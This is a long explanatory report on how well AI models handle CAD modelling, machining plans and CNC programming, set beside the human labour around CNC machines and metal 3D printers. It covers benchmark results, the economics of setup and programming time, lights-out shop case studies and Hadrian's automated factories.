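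Scores have since risen steeply. Each score is the volume shared by the two solids divided by the total volume they cover, so a perfect copy scores 1. *CADMAGEDDON* (Pavlov, Gavrilov and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.355 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.963 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra almost level with Sonnet. Sonnet, Opus and Astra could run their code, look at the result and revise it. No listed model without such tools scored above 0.747.

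A part can have a high overlap score and still be useless. If a model of a 100 mm cube lacks a 10 mm hole that should run through it, the overlap is still above 0.99. *CAD-bench*, which tests both the shape of parts and whether they work, found that AI agents built a right-angle gearbox in 96.9% of attempts but averaged only 4.0% on the full functional score. On a harder successor to BenchCAD, the best leaderboard score for rebuilding parts from four views was 0.59.

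Agents seem to find drawings with dimensions easier than written descriptions. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), a test from the CAD software company gNucleus AI, includes 40 engineering drawings and 60 written descriptions. Claude Opus 5.5, running in the Claude Code agent, averaged 84.66% on the drawings and 61.03% overall, which implies about 45% on the written tasks. The written tasks can be very demanding. One lists 86 dimensions for a plate with 18 internal openings. An agent also loses marks if the checking software can't find those dimensions in the file, so a low score doesn't always mean the shape is wrong.

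Pavlov and colleagues got better results from a much smaller language model by leaving exact dimensions to geometric software. Their system starts from a mesh of the finished shape, which gives more information than pictures. The model chooses which feature to build next and where, and the software fits the dimensions to the mesh. On the public parts of the harder BenchCAD test, the system scored 0.933, while the same model in a general-purpose coding agent scored 0.790 from the same meshes.

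### Two tests of machining plans

In April 2025, Karvonen, an AI researcher who had machined prototype rocket engine parts, described a simple test in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*. The test was to write a detailed plan for making one slender brass part with a three-axis mill and a two-axis lathe, a task that a machinist in a typical job shop would consider routine.

Most models misread the picture and so failed before they reached the machining. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic missed obvious flats and holes or added holes that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, so only its plans were worth examining in detail.

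Those plans contained steps that no machinist could carry out. The part needed flats and threaded holes near one end and a cross-hole near the other. Gemini's plans typically had the machinist clamp the end that needed the cross-hole, machine the features at the free end, then rotate the whole clamp by 90° and drill. But the clamp turns with the part, so it would still cover where the hole had to go. Fixing the plan would require gripping the part elsewhere, not just changing the speed or cutter, and the new grip could change the order of the other steps too.

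Gemini also did not account for how easily the part would bend. Karvonen's rule of thumb is that parts more than three times as long as they are wide need special care, and this one was more than ten times as long as it was wide. Under a given force, the distance a bar held at one end bends grows with the cube of its length, so at the same diameter, a bar with a ratio of ten bends about 37 times as far as one with a ratio of three. The brass could bend away from the tool or vibrate against it (chatter), and either would spoil the surface and the dimensions.

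When asked about chatter, Gemini suggested a tailstock, a support that presses on the free end of a workpiece. Textbooks recommend this for long parts, but the pressure could bow such a thin piece of brass. An experienced machinist might start with a 19 mm bar to make a 4.8 mm part and cut to the final diameter in a single deep pass. Stiffness rises with the fourth power of diameter, so the uncut bar supporting the metal next to the tool is about 256 times as stiff as the finished part. Textbooks usually recommend several light passes, so a model that had learned mainly from them would be unlikely to suggest a single deep one.

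These results are partly out of date. Informal reruns of the test on newer models, up to Claude Fable 5, found better vision but little or no improvement in spatial reasoning. However, the test covers only one part, and because it asks for a written plan, models can't check their work with geometry software.

*Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes a 2026 test at the company Amodo. Its co-founder Andy gave models engineering drawings of two lathe parts and asked for a structured list of operations. A program then applied about 30 to 50 pass/fail checks to each plan. One checked that roughing came before finishing, and others that diameters and positions were within tolerance.

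Andy found that plans scoring between 95% and 100% usually contained at least one error serious enough to ruin the part. If a plan omits resetting the lathe's position readout after the first cut, every later length is wrong. If it omits a support that the part needs, the part bends and later diameters are wrong. A few errors are harmless, such as choosing a four-jaw chuck where a three-jaw one would be quicker to set up.

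This standard is hard to meet with a long plan. If a plan had 40 independent checks and a model passed each one 98% of the time, only 45% of its plans would be free of errors. At 95% per check, the figure would be 13%. Real errors aren't independent, since one missing support can cause a plan to fail several checks at once. Scores could therefore jump once a model reliably includes a few important steps.

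No model produced a fully working plan for the harder of the two parts. Models often got lost in long reasoning on that part and failed to return an answer the program could score. But every model rejected a bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm for both the lathe's grip and the final cut that separates the part. The models also usually put the operations in a sensible order and removed the support before that final cut.

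Andy also let the models review their own plans, with anywhere from zero to 20 lines of hints about common mistakes, but their scores didn't improve. Rereading a plan gives a model no new information about the metal, whereas a simulated cut can show where the plan went wrong.

### Programs scored by simulation

Early research on language models in machining often used them to write G-code directly. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one comparison in which GPT-4 wrote more correct toolpaths than GPT-3.5 but could handle only simple operations such as drilling. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) describes another early system, GLLM, which uses a small model trained specifically on G-code. GLLM compares its toolpath with a known safe one and revises the code if they differ too much. Other researchers have used models to find errors. *Few-Shot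 VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) gave a vision-language model the program and a picture of the lathe's control screen. Showing the model a few worked examples first made it better at finding errors on the screen and mismatches between the screen and the code.

The *MillBill* comparison of November 2026 is a much stronger test of current models. It used 100 parts from GrabCAD, a public library of designs, 90 of which needed more than one clamping. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received the CAD model, the stock, the material and a library of 75 cutters. They could write and run their own geometry software, with a budget of $2 per part, but got no feedback on the finished program. A simulator then cut each part and measured how much of its surface lay within 0.1 mm of the design.

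The *MillBill* system divides the work differently. A mid-sized language model running on local computers proposes operations, tools and cutting parameters. Geometric software calculates every coordinate, simulates the cut and returns the errors. The system keeps the best of up to three attempts.

The average scores put this system first, but the results for individual parts tell a more complicated story:

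| System | Average surface within 0.1 mm | Parts at 100.0% | Parts below 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MillBill* | 97.4% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 29 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% | 14 | 49 |

GPT-6 Astra produced far more parts with essentially no error, but also more bad ones. One part had only 1.1% of its surface within tolerance, which alone lowered the model's average by about one percentage point. The two general-purpose models mostly made errors in converting coordinates for cuts from the side or in allowing for the size of the tool. GPT-6 Astra might be the more useful system, despite its lower average, for a shop that needs complete parts and can use simulation to discard the failures.

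The language model contributes little to the *MillBill* result. With the model switched off, the standard plan and the geometric software still reached 97.0%. Choosing the right clamping directions matters far more, since restricting the system to cuts from above lowered its score to 66.4%. When the same small model had to write its own geometry code, it scored 7.9%, below the 10.6% that the uncut stock would have scored.

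Feedback improved the combined system's results, whereas self-review had not helped the models in Amodo's test. The first attempt averaged 95.6% and the second 97.2%. On one part, an operation meant to remove sharp edges had cut into 7.5% of the surface. The simulation located the damage, the model deleted the operation, and the next attempt was 99.9% within tolerance. Feedback isn't enough for a model that programs poorly, though. When the small model wrote its own code, it still scored 7.9% after two rounds of feedback.

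These results refute any claim that current models can't do the geometry of machining, but not Karvonen's more specific objections, because the simulator doesn't include a vice or clamp. A plan that grips the part where the cutter has to go could score 100%. The simulator also leaves out bending, vibration, tool wear and the shape of threads. The test used only parts that a three-axis mill could reach almost completely, which excludes many turbine blades and similar shapes. The 0.1 mm tolerance is also loose for surfaces that must fit closely.

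### Commercial programming tools

Companies that sell automatic programming also tend to divide the work between AI and conventional CAM software. The best-known specialist is probably CloudNC, a British company whose CAM Assist plug-in works with packages such as Autodesk Fusion and Mastercam. A programmer sets up the job, including the stock, the workholding and the available tools. The plug-in proposes operations, tools and cutting parameters, and the CAM package calculates the toolpaths. The programmer then edits the plan, simulates it and produces the G-code.

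This arrangement leaves the clamping to a person, which avoids the most damaging error in Karvonen's test. It also lets the programmer correct a single bad operation without starting over. CloudNC claims CAM Assist can automate up to 80% of the programming for parts cut in three axes, including on five-axis machines that tilt the part and lock it in place before cutting.

That is a vendor's figure, and there seems to be no independent count of how many proposed operations programmers keep, change or delete. Much of the published praise from users appears in vendors' own case studies. The percentage can also be misleading, because automating 80% of the operations doesn't save 80% of the time if the remaining 20% are the difficult ones.

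Even a real saving of 80% in programming time would shorten the whole job by less. Suppose a new part takes five hours to program and two hours to set up at the machine. Cutting the programming to one hour would reduce the total from seven hours to three, a saving of 57%. A repeat order would save nothing because the program already exists.

Hexagon, a large supplier of manufacturing software, claims that its ProPlanAI tool can cut programming time by up to 75%. The tool draws on a shop's earlier programs, so its suggestions can follow that shop's habits. Toolpath, an American start-up, combines automatic programming with cost estimates for quotations. Both companies, like CloudNC, sell their products as aids to programmers, and the person who approves a program remains responsible for what happens when the machine runs it.

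### Where the training data could come from

Coding models improved partly because software can test code automatically, millions of times, at little cost. Karvonen argues that physical work is harder to learn this way. Machinists rely on tacit knowledge, skills they learn from experience and rarely write down. A defect may show up only years later. Trial and error with real machines is slow and dangerous, and a single mistake can cause hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage.

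But Karvonen also notes that machining is unusually well suited to simulation, because CAM software can accurately simulate most operations. Researchers have begun to use CAM software to produce training data in bulk. *Boundary Representation-Driven Graph Transformer Modeling for Machining Operation Sequencing* (2026) describes scripts in Siemens NX, a commercial CAD and CAM package, that varied the dimensions of parts and automatically updated their process plans. The scripts produced 2,991 matched pairs of parts and plans.

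*CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested on a larger scale how well such training transfers to real work. The team generated about 50,000 simulated machining jobs, trained a model on most of them, and tested it on 800 records from real CNC machines that were not used in training. The main score, F1, is 1 when a program removes exactly the right metal, and it falls when the program removes metal that should stay or leaves metal that should go. From new simulated parts to real ones, the model's score fell from 0.90 to 0.81, and the share of unwanted metal left behind rose from 4% to 18%.

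Most of the skill therefore carried over, although the test's simulator divided each part into cells 4 mm across, far too large to check a normal tolerance. The real records came from laboratory machines rather than a wide range of job shops. The scoring compared simulated shapes, and nobody cut metal with the model's programs.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a correct list of operations is a poor guide to whether a program works. When they stopped the model from taking account of earlier cuts as it drew each toolpath, it still got the whole sequence right about 83% of the time, but its metal-removal score fell from 0.90 to 0.31. A model trained only on written process plans would probably miss much of what a programmer has to know.

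Andy suspects that old hard drives in machine shops already hold a valuable dataset of drawings, inspection results and the G-code that made the parts. These records would include many shapes and practices that researchers wouldn't think to simulate. They would also have gaps, because G-code doesn't record the vice or the programmer's reasons for choosing a slow feed or an unusual order of operations. An operator may also have turned the feed down at the control panel without changing the file. Shops may refuse to share customers' designs, and any records they do share will need cleaning. Zhou and colleagues gathered more than 2,000 candidates, and 50 machining experts helped reduce them to the 800 in the test.

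Simulation looks most promising for errors of shape and access. If a clamp covers a hole, a simulator that included the clamp could detect the mistake and give a model a clear signal to learn from. Bending is harder to simulate but still partly predictable, since engineers have formulas for cutting forces and the stiffness of bars. Chatter, tool wear and the way a thin wall springs back after a cut depend on the particular machine and workpiece, so for these a model would probably need measurements from real cuts.

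Those measurements would be expensive but not necessarily scarce. Twenty automated mills, each making two test cuts an hour for 20 hours a day, would complete 800 cuts a day, or about 290,000 a year. That is nearly six times the number of simulated jobs in CNCGEN. To reach that rate, the mills would need equipment to load and clamp each block, clear away the chips and measure the result without waiting for a machinist.

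## The work people do around a CNC machine

A machinist who receives a correct program for a new part may still need two hours to make one good part. Most of that time goes to physical work, such as clamping the block and measuring the tools, which better programming software does little to shorten. Shops still need people to do this work for unfamiliar parts, but they have automated much of it for parts they make repeatedly, and some run machines unattended for 80 to 100 hours a week.

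### One job through the shop

Sawing the block for the aluminium bracket in the programming example is one of the easier steps to automate. A modern bandsaw can advance a bar and cut it to length by itself, but a person usually finds the right alloy on the rack, loads the bar and carries the blocks to the mill. Aerospace customers want records that trace each part to a batch of metal, so a mix-up at the saw can make a correctly shaped part unsaleable.

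An ordinary vice can hold the rectangular block for the first clamping. Once a part has a more complicated outline, machinists often fit soft jaws, which are blank pieces of aluminium, and mill the part's shape into them. The jaws need their own program and fit only that part. The machinist also has to judge how tightly to clamp it. If the grip is too weak, the cutter can pull the block out of the vice. If it is too strong, thin walls bend while the mill cuts them and spring out of tolerance when the vice opens. The right force depends on friction, the sharpness of the cutter and how much metal is left, none of which is in the CAD model.

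Next, the machinist fixes each cutter in a holder and measures how far it sticks out. If the length recorded in the controller is 0.1 mm too short, the pocket will be 0.1 mm too deep. A presetter, a bench instrument that measures tools before they go into the machine, can send the lengths straight to the controller. Assembling the tools is harder to automate, because a robot would have to choose the right cutter, holder and cutter-gripping sleeve from many sizes and tighten them correctly.

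Setting the zero point is more automated, since a touch probe can measure the block's position. But the probing program needs the block's approximate position to start, and a chip stuck to one face gives a false reading.

The first run of a new program is slow. The operator turns down the top travel speed, steps through the program a line at a time and watches the display of the distance left in the current move. If it shows 50 mm when the tool is 10 mm above the vice, the operator stops the machine. Simulation can't catch such a collision if the vice is not where the computer model places it. Johann (2026) notes in *From On-Control Programming to Collision-Free Machining* that the digital workflow often ends when the program reaches the shop floor. The article describes an attempt by the machine builder Chiron and the software company ModuleWorks to extend it, with collision avoidance inside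 the controller and a camera that monitors the working area before cutting starts.

Turning the bracket on its side and clamping it again can introduce another error. If a chip 0.1 mm thick is trapped under one edge of a part 50 mm wide, the part tilts, and the far end of a 40 mm deep hole will be 0.08 mm out of line. To prevent this, a machinist wipes the jaws and feels for grit with a thumb. Automated fixtures can blow the surfaces clean, and some use air pressure to detect a gap under the part, but these fixtures have to suit the part's shape.

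Chips also build up during the cut. At 12 cm³ a minute, the rate in the earlier G-code example, a mill removes almost 6 litres of solid aluminium in eight hours, and loose chips can take up ten times as much space. Conveyors and jets of coolant carry most of the chips away. Tough, ductile metals can come off in long strings that wrap around the tool, and an operator then has to stop the machine and pull them out.

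Tools wear as they cut, which changes their size and makes them more likely to break. Machinists judge wear partly by looking at the cutting edge and listening to the machine. They then adjust the tool's recorded dimensions or fit a new tool. A fixed replacement schedule avoids this judgement, but it discards tools that are still usable and can't prevent sudden breaks.

The finished bracket still has burrs, thin ragged edges left by the cutter. The mill can trim many of them if the programmer adds another pass, and a tumbling barrel of abrasive stones can smooth exposed edges in bulk. Burrs inside the part, such as where one hole breaks into another, are harder to remove. Burrs also grow as the tool wears, so a robot following a fixed path can leave part of a large burr behind or cut too deeply where the burr is small.

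Shops still pay people to deburr and finish parts. *Deburr Technician*, a listing on the job board of the venture investor Space Capital, covers correcting thread sizes, polishing surfaces, and washing and tumbling parts. In 2026 Precinmac, which makes precision parts for aerospace and semiconductor companies, advertised for someone to remove burrs with hand and power tools and required previous experience.

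### Human minutes per part

How much of this work falls on each part depends on the size of the batch. For a batch of n parts, the human minutes per part are roughly:

h(n) = (P + kS + F) / n + v

P is the programming time, S is the setup time for one clamping, k is the number of clampings, and F is the time spent checking the first part. The last term, v, is the work that every part needs, such as loading, unloading and deburring.

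Suppose P is 120 minutes, S is 45, k is 2, F is 30 and v is 10. The work done once per batch then totals 240 minutes. A single part takes 250 minutes of human work, parts in a batch of ten take 34 minutes each, and parts in a batch of 1,000 take about 10. A third clamping, which the bracket needs, would add 45 minutes to a single part but 4.5 minutes to each part in a batch of ten.

Automating the programming would save the largest share of human time on one-off parts. If AI did all of it without help, human time per part would fall by 48% to 130 minutes for a single part, by 35% to 22 minutes in a batch of ten, and by only about 1% to about 10 minutes in a batch of 1,000.

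The trade magazine Modern Machine Shop regularly compares the American shops that score best in its Top Shops survey with the rest. The magazine's *What It Takes to Be a Top Shop* reports a median setup time of 37 minutes for the leading shops and one hour for the others. The leading shops are more likely to have quick-change fixtures (67% versus 41%) and tool presetters (52% versus 35%).

The survey measures setup time from the last good piece of one run to the first good piece of the next. That time already includes much of the first-part check, so F should be zero when these figures are used in the formula. Two clampings at one hour each take 120 minutes, the same as the total for setup and checking in the example above.

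Other editions of the survey give longer setup times. Modern Machine Shop's *Top Shops Executive Summary* from an earlier year reports averages of 77 minutes for leading shops and 138 for others. In 2015 the leading shops were slower, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 68 for the others, and Modern Machine Shop suggested that they might be making more complex parts. MSC Direct's *How to Reduce CNC Setup Time to 15 Minutes*, from a tool supplier's magazine, sets a goal of 15 minutes for repeat jobs but suggests that many shops take a few hours or even half a shift.

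The table applies these setup times to a part with two clampings, with programming still at 120 minutes and handling at 10.

| Setup time per clamping | One part | One part, no programming | Each of ten parts | Each of ten, no programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes (goal for repeat jobs) | 160 | 40 | 25 | 13 |
| 37 minutes (leading shops, median) | 204 | 84 | 29 | 17 |
| 60 minutes (other shops, median) | 250 | 130 | 34 | 22 |
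| 90 minutes (leading shops in 2015, median) | 310 | 190 | 40 | 28 |
| 138 minutes (other shops, earlier average) | 406 | 286 | 50 | 38 |

Programming makes up three-quarters of the work on a single new part when setup takes 15 minutes, but less than a third when setup takes 138 minutes. Faster setups and automatic programming therefore each make the other more valuable.

These survey figures are only a proxy for human work, because they measure how long the machine goes without making a good part. A shop can shorten that gap by assembling the next job's tools and fixtures while the machine is still cutting, but this may not save any work. Harmoni's *Changeover Time*, a factory study with the same limitation, reports that ORS Bearings reduced total setup time on a line of 17 turning machines from 1,418 to 930 minutes, or from about 83 to 55 minutes per machine.

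Judging by employment figures, programming also seems to be the smaller part of the work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 300,000 machinists and well over 100,000 CNC tool operators, but only about 30,000 people whose main job is programming the tools. Many machinists also write programs, so the real difference is smaller.

For large batches, human time per part depends almost entirely on v. The 10-minute value assumes that nobody stands by the machine while it cuts. If an operator watches one machine through a 30-minute cycle, v rises to 40 minutes, and the human time per part in a batch of 1,000 also rises to about 40 minutes. Cutting v from 10 minutes to one would reduce the time per part in that batch from about 10 minutes to 1.2, which is why shops with long runs spend so much on equipment that loads and monitors the machine.

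### Equipment that replaces an operator

The simplest loading equipment is the bar feeder, which pushes a long bar through the hollow spindle of a lathe. The lathe makes a part from the end of the bar and cuts it off, and the feeder pushes the bar forward for the next one. A 3-metre bar yields about 55 parts, each 50 mm long. With ten bars in its magazine, the feeder could supply material for more than 500 parts without anyone touching it. Changing to another part of the same diameter may need only a new program and a few different tools, but the feeder can't be used for parts that start as rectangular blocks.

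According to MSC Direct, a lathe can often run for an extra shift or two with a bar feeder and a probing system. A vertical mill needs more: a robot to load and unload it, a conveyor for the parts, an automatic vice or pallet system, and an effective way to remove chips. The magazine describes horizontal mills as the easiest machines to automate, especially with a set of pallets. Their spindles are horizontal, so chips tend to fall away from the work.

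A pallet is a removable plate or block that carries clamped workpieces and locks into the machine in a precisely known position. In a pallet pool, people load many pallets during the day, and the machine swaps them in and out by itself. Focused on Machining's *How Customers Benefit from Our Lights-Out Manufacturing Capabilities* describes a mill with room for 275 tools and 12 four-sided pallets, which give it 48 faces for holding work. The company says the mill will run until it has no work left.

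A pool like this can hold a different job on every face. People still have to clamp the parts, but they can do it in advance, at a convenient time and away from the spindle. The number of tool places can also limit variety. If each job needed 40 tools that no other job used, 275 tool places would be enough for only six jobs, however many pallets were available. Simple parts need far fewer tools and can share many of them.

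A robot arm can load blocks into a single vice instead. MIT's *Auto Machine Shop* (2024), a class page that matches shop tasks with equipment, pairs a robot arm with a hydraulic vice and aluminium soft jaws for unloading parts. The arm can make almost any movement, but its gripper and the jaws must fit the part, so someone who changes the job may have to change both and teach the robot new positions. An older Modern Machine Shop survey found that 26% of leading shops used robots to load machines and that the share had stopped growing.

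Other equipment handles checks and adjustments that an operator would otherwise make. A probe can measure a finished surface while the part is still in the machine, and the controller can correct the next cut. To manage wear, a controller can count the minutes each tool has spent cutting and switch to an identical spare when the tool reaches its limit. The MIT list includes laser systems that measure tools and detect broken ones. Some controllers also monitor the power the spindle draws, since a blunt tool usually needs more and a broken one may need almost none. Setting the alarm limits is difficult for a new part because nobody yet knows how much power a normal cut draws.

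### What happens when everyone goes home

Most machine shops that report their hours still leave their machines idle for more than half the day. Modern Machine Shop's *Top Shops Executive Summary* (2015) gives a median of 11 hours a day in production for leading shops and 10 for others. Machines spent 75% of that time cutting at the leading shops and 65% at the others, which suggests about 8 hours of cutting a day at the leading shops and 6.5 at the others. Both figures are much higher than the 1980 estimates for low-volume production. The shops chose to take part and reported their own figures, so typical shops may do worse, but there may still be less spare capacity during the day than the 1980 estimates imply.

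Nights and weekends offer more room for unattended running. The best-documented case is Hogge Precision Parts, a contract machining company in South Carolina that mostly makes turned parts from bar stock. Its first attempt was deceptively easy, according to Modern Machine Shop's *From Aggravation to Lights-Out Production*. The staff left a lathe making brass parts overnight and found 500 finished pieces in the morning, enough to complete the customer's order.

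Problems began when the company tried to do the same on other machines. A bar feeder would occasionally fail to trip a switch, a chip would wedge in a chuck, or a tool would break instead of wearing gradually. During the day an operator fixed such faults in a minute or two, often without thinking of them as faults. At night each one could stop production for hours. Plant manager Dan Hogge found that a single process might have eight to ten rare problems, and that solving one often just let the process run long enough for the next to appear.

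Several rare faults can together stop many runs. If eight independent faults each stop one run in 20, the chance of completing a run is 66% (0.95^8). For 95% of runs to finish, each fault would have to stop fewer than about one run in 156. A shop can't tell from a few good nights whether it has reached that level. Hogge's staff knew they had succeeded only when they looked back on several weeks without a new problem, about six months after they started.

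Ordinary maintenance solved much of the problem. The company fixed unreliable switches sooner and kept its coolant cleaner. It also studied which machines stayed accurate as the temperature changed overnight, and found that some of the older ones were the most stable. Most of its machines eventually ran unattended for at least 80 hours a week, and newer ones that managed worn tools automatically reached 100. The staffed shift covered at most 45 hours. The company's 45 employees handled more sales than 70 had before the 2008 financial crisis.

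Some people still came in at night to empty the carousel that collected finished parts. On certain jobs it filled up after four hours, and emptying it allowed another four hours of production. The carousel kept parts from dropping onto each other and getting damaged. Unloading also matters at Precision Tool Technologies, a Minnesota shop that runs lathes and five-axis mills from bar feeders through nights and weekends. Modern Machine Shop's *In Lights-Out Machining, Part Loading Is Not the Problem* reports that the way parts leave the shop's machines affects both part quality and how long the system can run.

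Precision Tool Technologies also combined long runs with variety. According to Modern Machine Shop's *Running Unattended at Night Lets Machine Shop Serve New Customers During Day*, it moved its optics-related work to unattended hours and used its one staffed shift for other kinds of jobs. Familiarity with a job seems to have mattered in earlier cases too. In Modern Machine Shop's *Succeeding at Lights Out*, a machinist recalls leaving a mill alone in 1992 while it cut 36 aluminium manifolds in a two-and-a-half-hour cycle. The machinist had already watched the same job run for weeks.

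Hogge's six months of improvements would help only partly with unfamiliar parts. A reliable bar feeder stays reliable when the part changes, but a new alloy can produce chips of a different shape, and a new toolpath can break a cutter in a way nobody has seen before. A shop that makes each part once never gets the repeated runs that reveal these faults, although it can reduce the risk by using conservative cutting speeds and designs similar to ones it has already made.

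The longest claimed period without staff is for spark erosion, or electrical discharge machining (EDM), which avoids most of these problems. It removes metal with small electrical discharges, so it exerts little force and makes no long chips. *Lights out EDM machine* (2002) describes a robot-loaded cell at Portway Tool and Gauge in England that could make complex tooling components without staff for up to two weeks at a time. The cell cost about £500,000, including two erosion machines and a measuring machine. Spark erosion is also slow, so a modest number of workpieces can keep such a cell busy for days.

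Remote monitoring can shorten a stoppage but may not end it. Michigan Public (2011) interviewed a shop owner, Greenwald, who received an alert at the beach when a machine stopped. Greenwald could view the machine through a camera, diagnose the fault and reload the program from anywhere, but someone had to go in to press start. Even a remote start command doesn't help if a broken tool or a jammed part caused the stoppage.

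Equipment alone rarely solves all these problems. Modern Machine Shop's *Merging Advances* notes that robots and pallet systems were available long before many shops could routinely run without staff. It attributes much of the progress to patiently removing small sources of delay and uncertainty, as happened at Hogge.

### Hadrian

Hadrian, a California company founded in 2020, makes precision parts for aerospace and defence customers in highly automated factories. Most figures about it come from the company or its chief executive, Chris Power. The profile *Hadrian* (Rudansky, Harrison and Senthil, 2025), published by the research arm of a venture capital firm, collects many of these figures.

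Hadrian's approach depends on making the physical work uniform. It uses standard machines and the same setup method whether it makes one part or a hundred. A laser measures each tool whenever the machine changes to it, so software can track wear that a machinist would otherwise judge by eye. A store of raw material and finished parts lets the machines keep working overnight. The company aims to automate 70% to 80% of the factory and gives people simple software for the rest, because Power thinks automating everything would take a decade.

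In February 2024 the company claimed to need one person for every five or six machines. Power later said its equipment was running 75% to 80% of the time, compared with 30% in ordinary aerospace manufacturing. According to Power, the only manual job is basically to "put the block of metal on and press go."

Hadrian's job advertisement *Factory Technician*, which mentions the company's 2026 funding, offers $20 an hour for work before and after machining. Technicians cut metal to size on an automated bandsaw, assemble and measure tools, mark serial numbers, and ship and receive parts. They also rework parts by hand to meet customers' requirements. The machines may do most of the cutting without help, but people still do many of the same tasks as in a conventional shop.

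The shift times also qualify Power's statement that everyone leaves at about 5 or 5:30 and the machines run themselves overnight. The first shift runs from 7:30 am to 4 pm, Monday to Friday. Hadrian's *Factory Technician* advertisement for a second shift in Torrance, California, lists hours of 3:30 pm to midnight, Sunday to Thursday. If these are the only shifts, the factory is staffed for 83 hours a week and unstaffed for 85. That would still allow about as much unattended running as Hogge achieved, but with more of the week staffed.

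Rudansky and colleagues report that Hadrian's Torrance factory makes about 10,000 "unique parts" a month and that programming a machine takes a couple of hours. They don't say whether "unique parts" means different designs or individual pieces. At two hours each, 10,000 new designs would need 20,000 hours of programming a month, or about 125 people working full time. The profile puts the whole company at roughly 130 people, so the parts are probably individual pieces or include many repeat designs.

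If it means pieces, 130 people working 160 hours a month would spend about two hours per part. Hadrian's *Forging Technicians & Operators* listing reports 350 employees, which would raise the figure to 5.6 hours. Both estimates far overstate factory labour because they include software engineers, managers and people preparing new sites. The parts may also be much more complex than the bracket. Still, the published numbers don't show that Hadrian uses unusually little labour per part.

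Power testified at a congressional hearing in April 2025 that the company's factories let workers be "ten times more productive", but gave no figures for comparable parts made elsewhere (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Made in the USA*, 2025). For a rough sense of scale, Hogge's sales per employee rose by somewhat more than 56%, the gain it would have made by matching its old sales with 45 people instead of 70.

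Hadrian's more believable achievement is in training. Power told the hearing that no one in the workforce had been inside a factory before joining, and that Hadrian could train people in 30 days instead of 10 to 20 years. The company had earlier made a slightly weaker claim, that fewer than 10% of the manufacturing team had been in a machine shop before their interview. Power has also said that experts still lead operations and step in when something goes wrong. But the entry-level advertisement doesn't require industry experience, which fits the claim that software lets beginners do much of the routine work.

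Hadrian appears to have convinced customers and investors. Lockheed Martin (2025) agreed to have the company install a cell of CNC machines, robots and inspection equipment at one of its missile sites. Hadrian has four sites and is still hiring and training operators, according to The Robot Report's *Hadrian raises $1.37B to accelerate U.S. defense, aerospace manufacturing* (2026). 256 Today's *Hadrian raises $1.37 billion to expand automated defense manufacturing* reports that Hadrian's new Alabama factory, which will make submarine components, should create up to 1,000 jobs.

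### Why small shops hesitate

About 90% of American machine shops have fewer than 20 employees, according to Rudansky and colleagues. They also give the average age of a machine shop operator as 63, which people often cite as evidence of a coming labour shortage. That figure may describe owners more than the people at the machines, since later in the same profile they say that the people who own and operate these firms are in their 60s on average.

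Theo Saville, chief executive of CloudNC, believes AI can relieve the shortage. In *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn't machines — it's knowledge*, Saville (2026) argues that factories depend too heavily on unwritten know-how that only a few people have. CloudNC's software already speeds up programming in hundreds of American factories, and he expects AI to spread to quoting, scheduling, setup and inspection. He has a commercial interest in this forecast, but Hadrian's training record gives it some support.

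The formula for human minutes doesn't capture this benefit because it counts all minutes equally. Software that shows a new employee which jaws to fit and how to tighten them might leave S at 45 minutes but remove the need for ten years of experience. If skilled machinists are scarce, that could expand production even though each part takes as much human time as before. An AI system could direct people this way without any robots, provided it could monitor the machine's state and detect workers' mistakes.

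Small manufacturers doubt that the available products fit their problems. In April 2026, a business news site at the City University of New York interviewed Chris Albert, who runs a Florida anchor maker with four machinists. "I don't see robots walking around here," Albert said of the shop floor, adding that the company tries not to waste time or money. Kyle Crum, who heads a precision manufacturer in Wisconsin, often sees developers offer solutions unrelated to manufacturers' problems. Brett Conner of the Society of Manufacturing Engineers said that small and medium-sized businesses always lag in adopting new technology.

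Their caution makes sense in a business with thin margins. Modern Machine Shop's *Inside the Top Shops Program* says saving a few minutes on a setup can make the difference between profit and loss. A robot that adds half an hour to every changeover could therefore hurt a shop that changes jobs several times a day. Easier programming would help, and CUNY describes a start-up, Trener Robotics, whose software lets standard industrial robots follow plain-English instructions, but the gripper and jaws would still have to fit each new part.

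Suppose a loading robot costs $150,000 and saves ten hours of work a week at $40 an hour. Over 50 weeks it saves $20,000, so it pays for itself in seven and a half years. If it also lets a mill run for 60 more hours a week, and each extra hour earns $50 after materials and tools, it brings in another $150,000 a year and pays for itself in less than 11 months. The second result depends on having enough suitable orders to fill the extra hours, which a shop with four machinists and a different job every few hours may not have.

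## The work people do around an industrial 3D printer

A metal printer can run for two days with little help, but most of the human work comes after the laser stops. The part is then buried in powder and essentially welded to a metal plate, as Modern Machine Shop's *After the Build Is Done Why Do the Bills Keep Coming?* explains. Nearly every part needs work after printing, however many the customer ordered. Plastic parts usually need less, and a few need almost none.

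### A metal part from plate to mill

Suppose a shop prints the aluminium bracket from the earlier examples by laser powder-bed fusion instead of milling it from a block.

| Step | What happens | Human work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build preparation | Software orients the part, adds supports and slices it | Checking and often changing the layout |
| Loading | A clean plate and fresh powder go into the printer | Manual |
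| Inert gas | Argon replaces the air | None |
| Build | The laser melts one layer after another | Occasional checks |
| Cooling | The plate and parts cool in the chamber | None |
| Powder removal | Loose powder comes out of the chamber and the part | Manual, or loading a machine that does it |
| Stress relief | A furnace heats the plate and part together | Loading and unloading |
| Cutting from the plate | A saw or electrified wire cuts along the plate | Setup and unloading |
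| Support removal | Pliers, chisels, grinders or a mill take off the supports | Mostly manual |
| Hot isostatic pressing, if needed | Hot gas at high pressure squeezes internal pores shut | Loading and unloading, often at another company |
| Machining | A mill or lathe cuts the accurate surfaces | A normal CNC setup |

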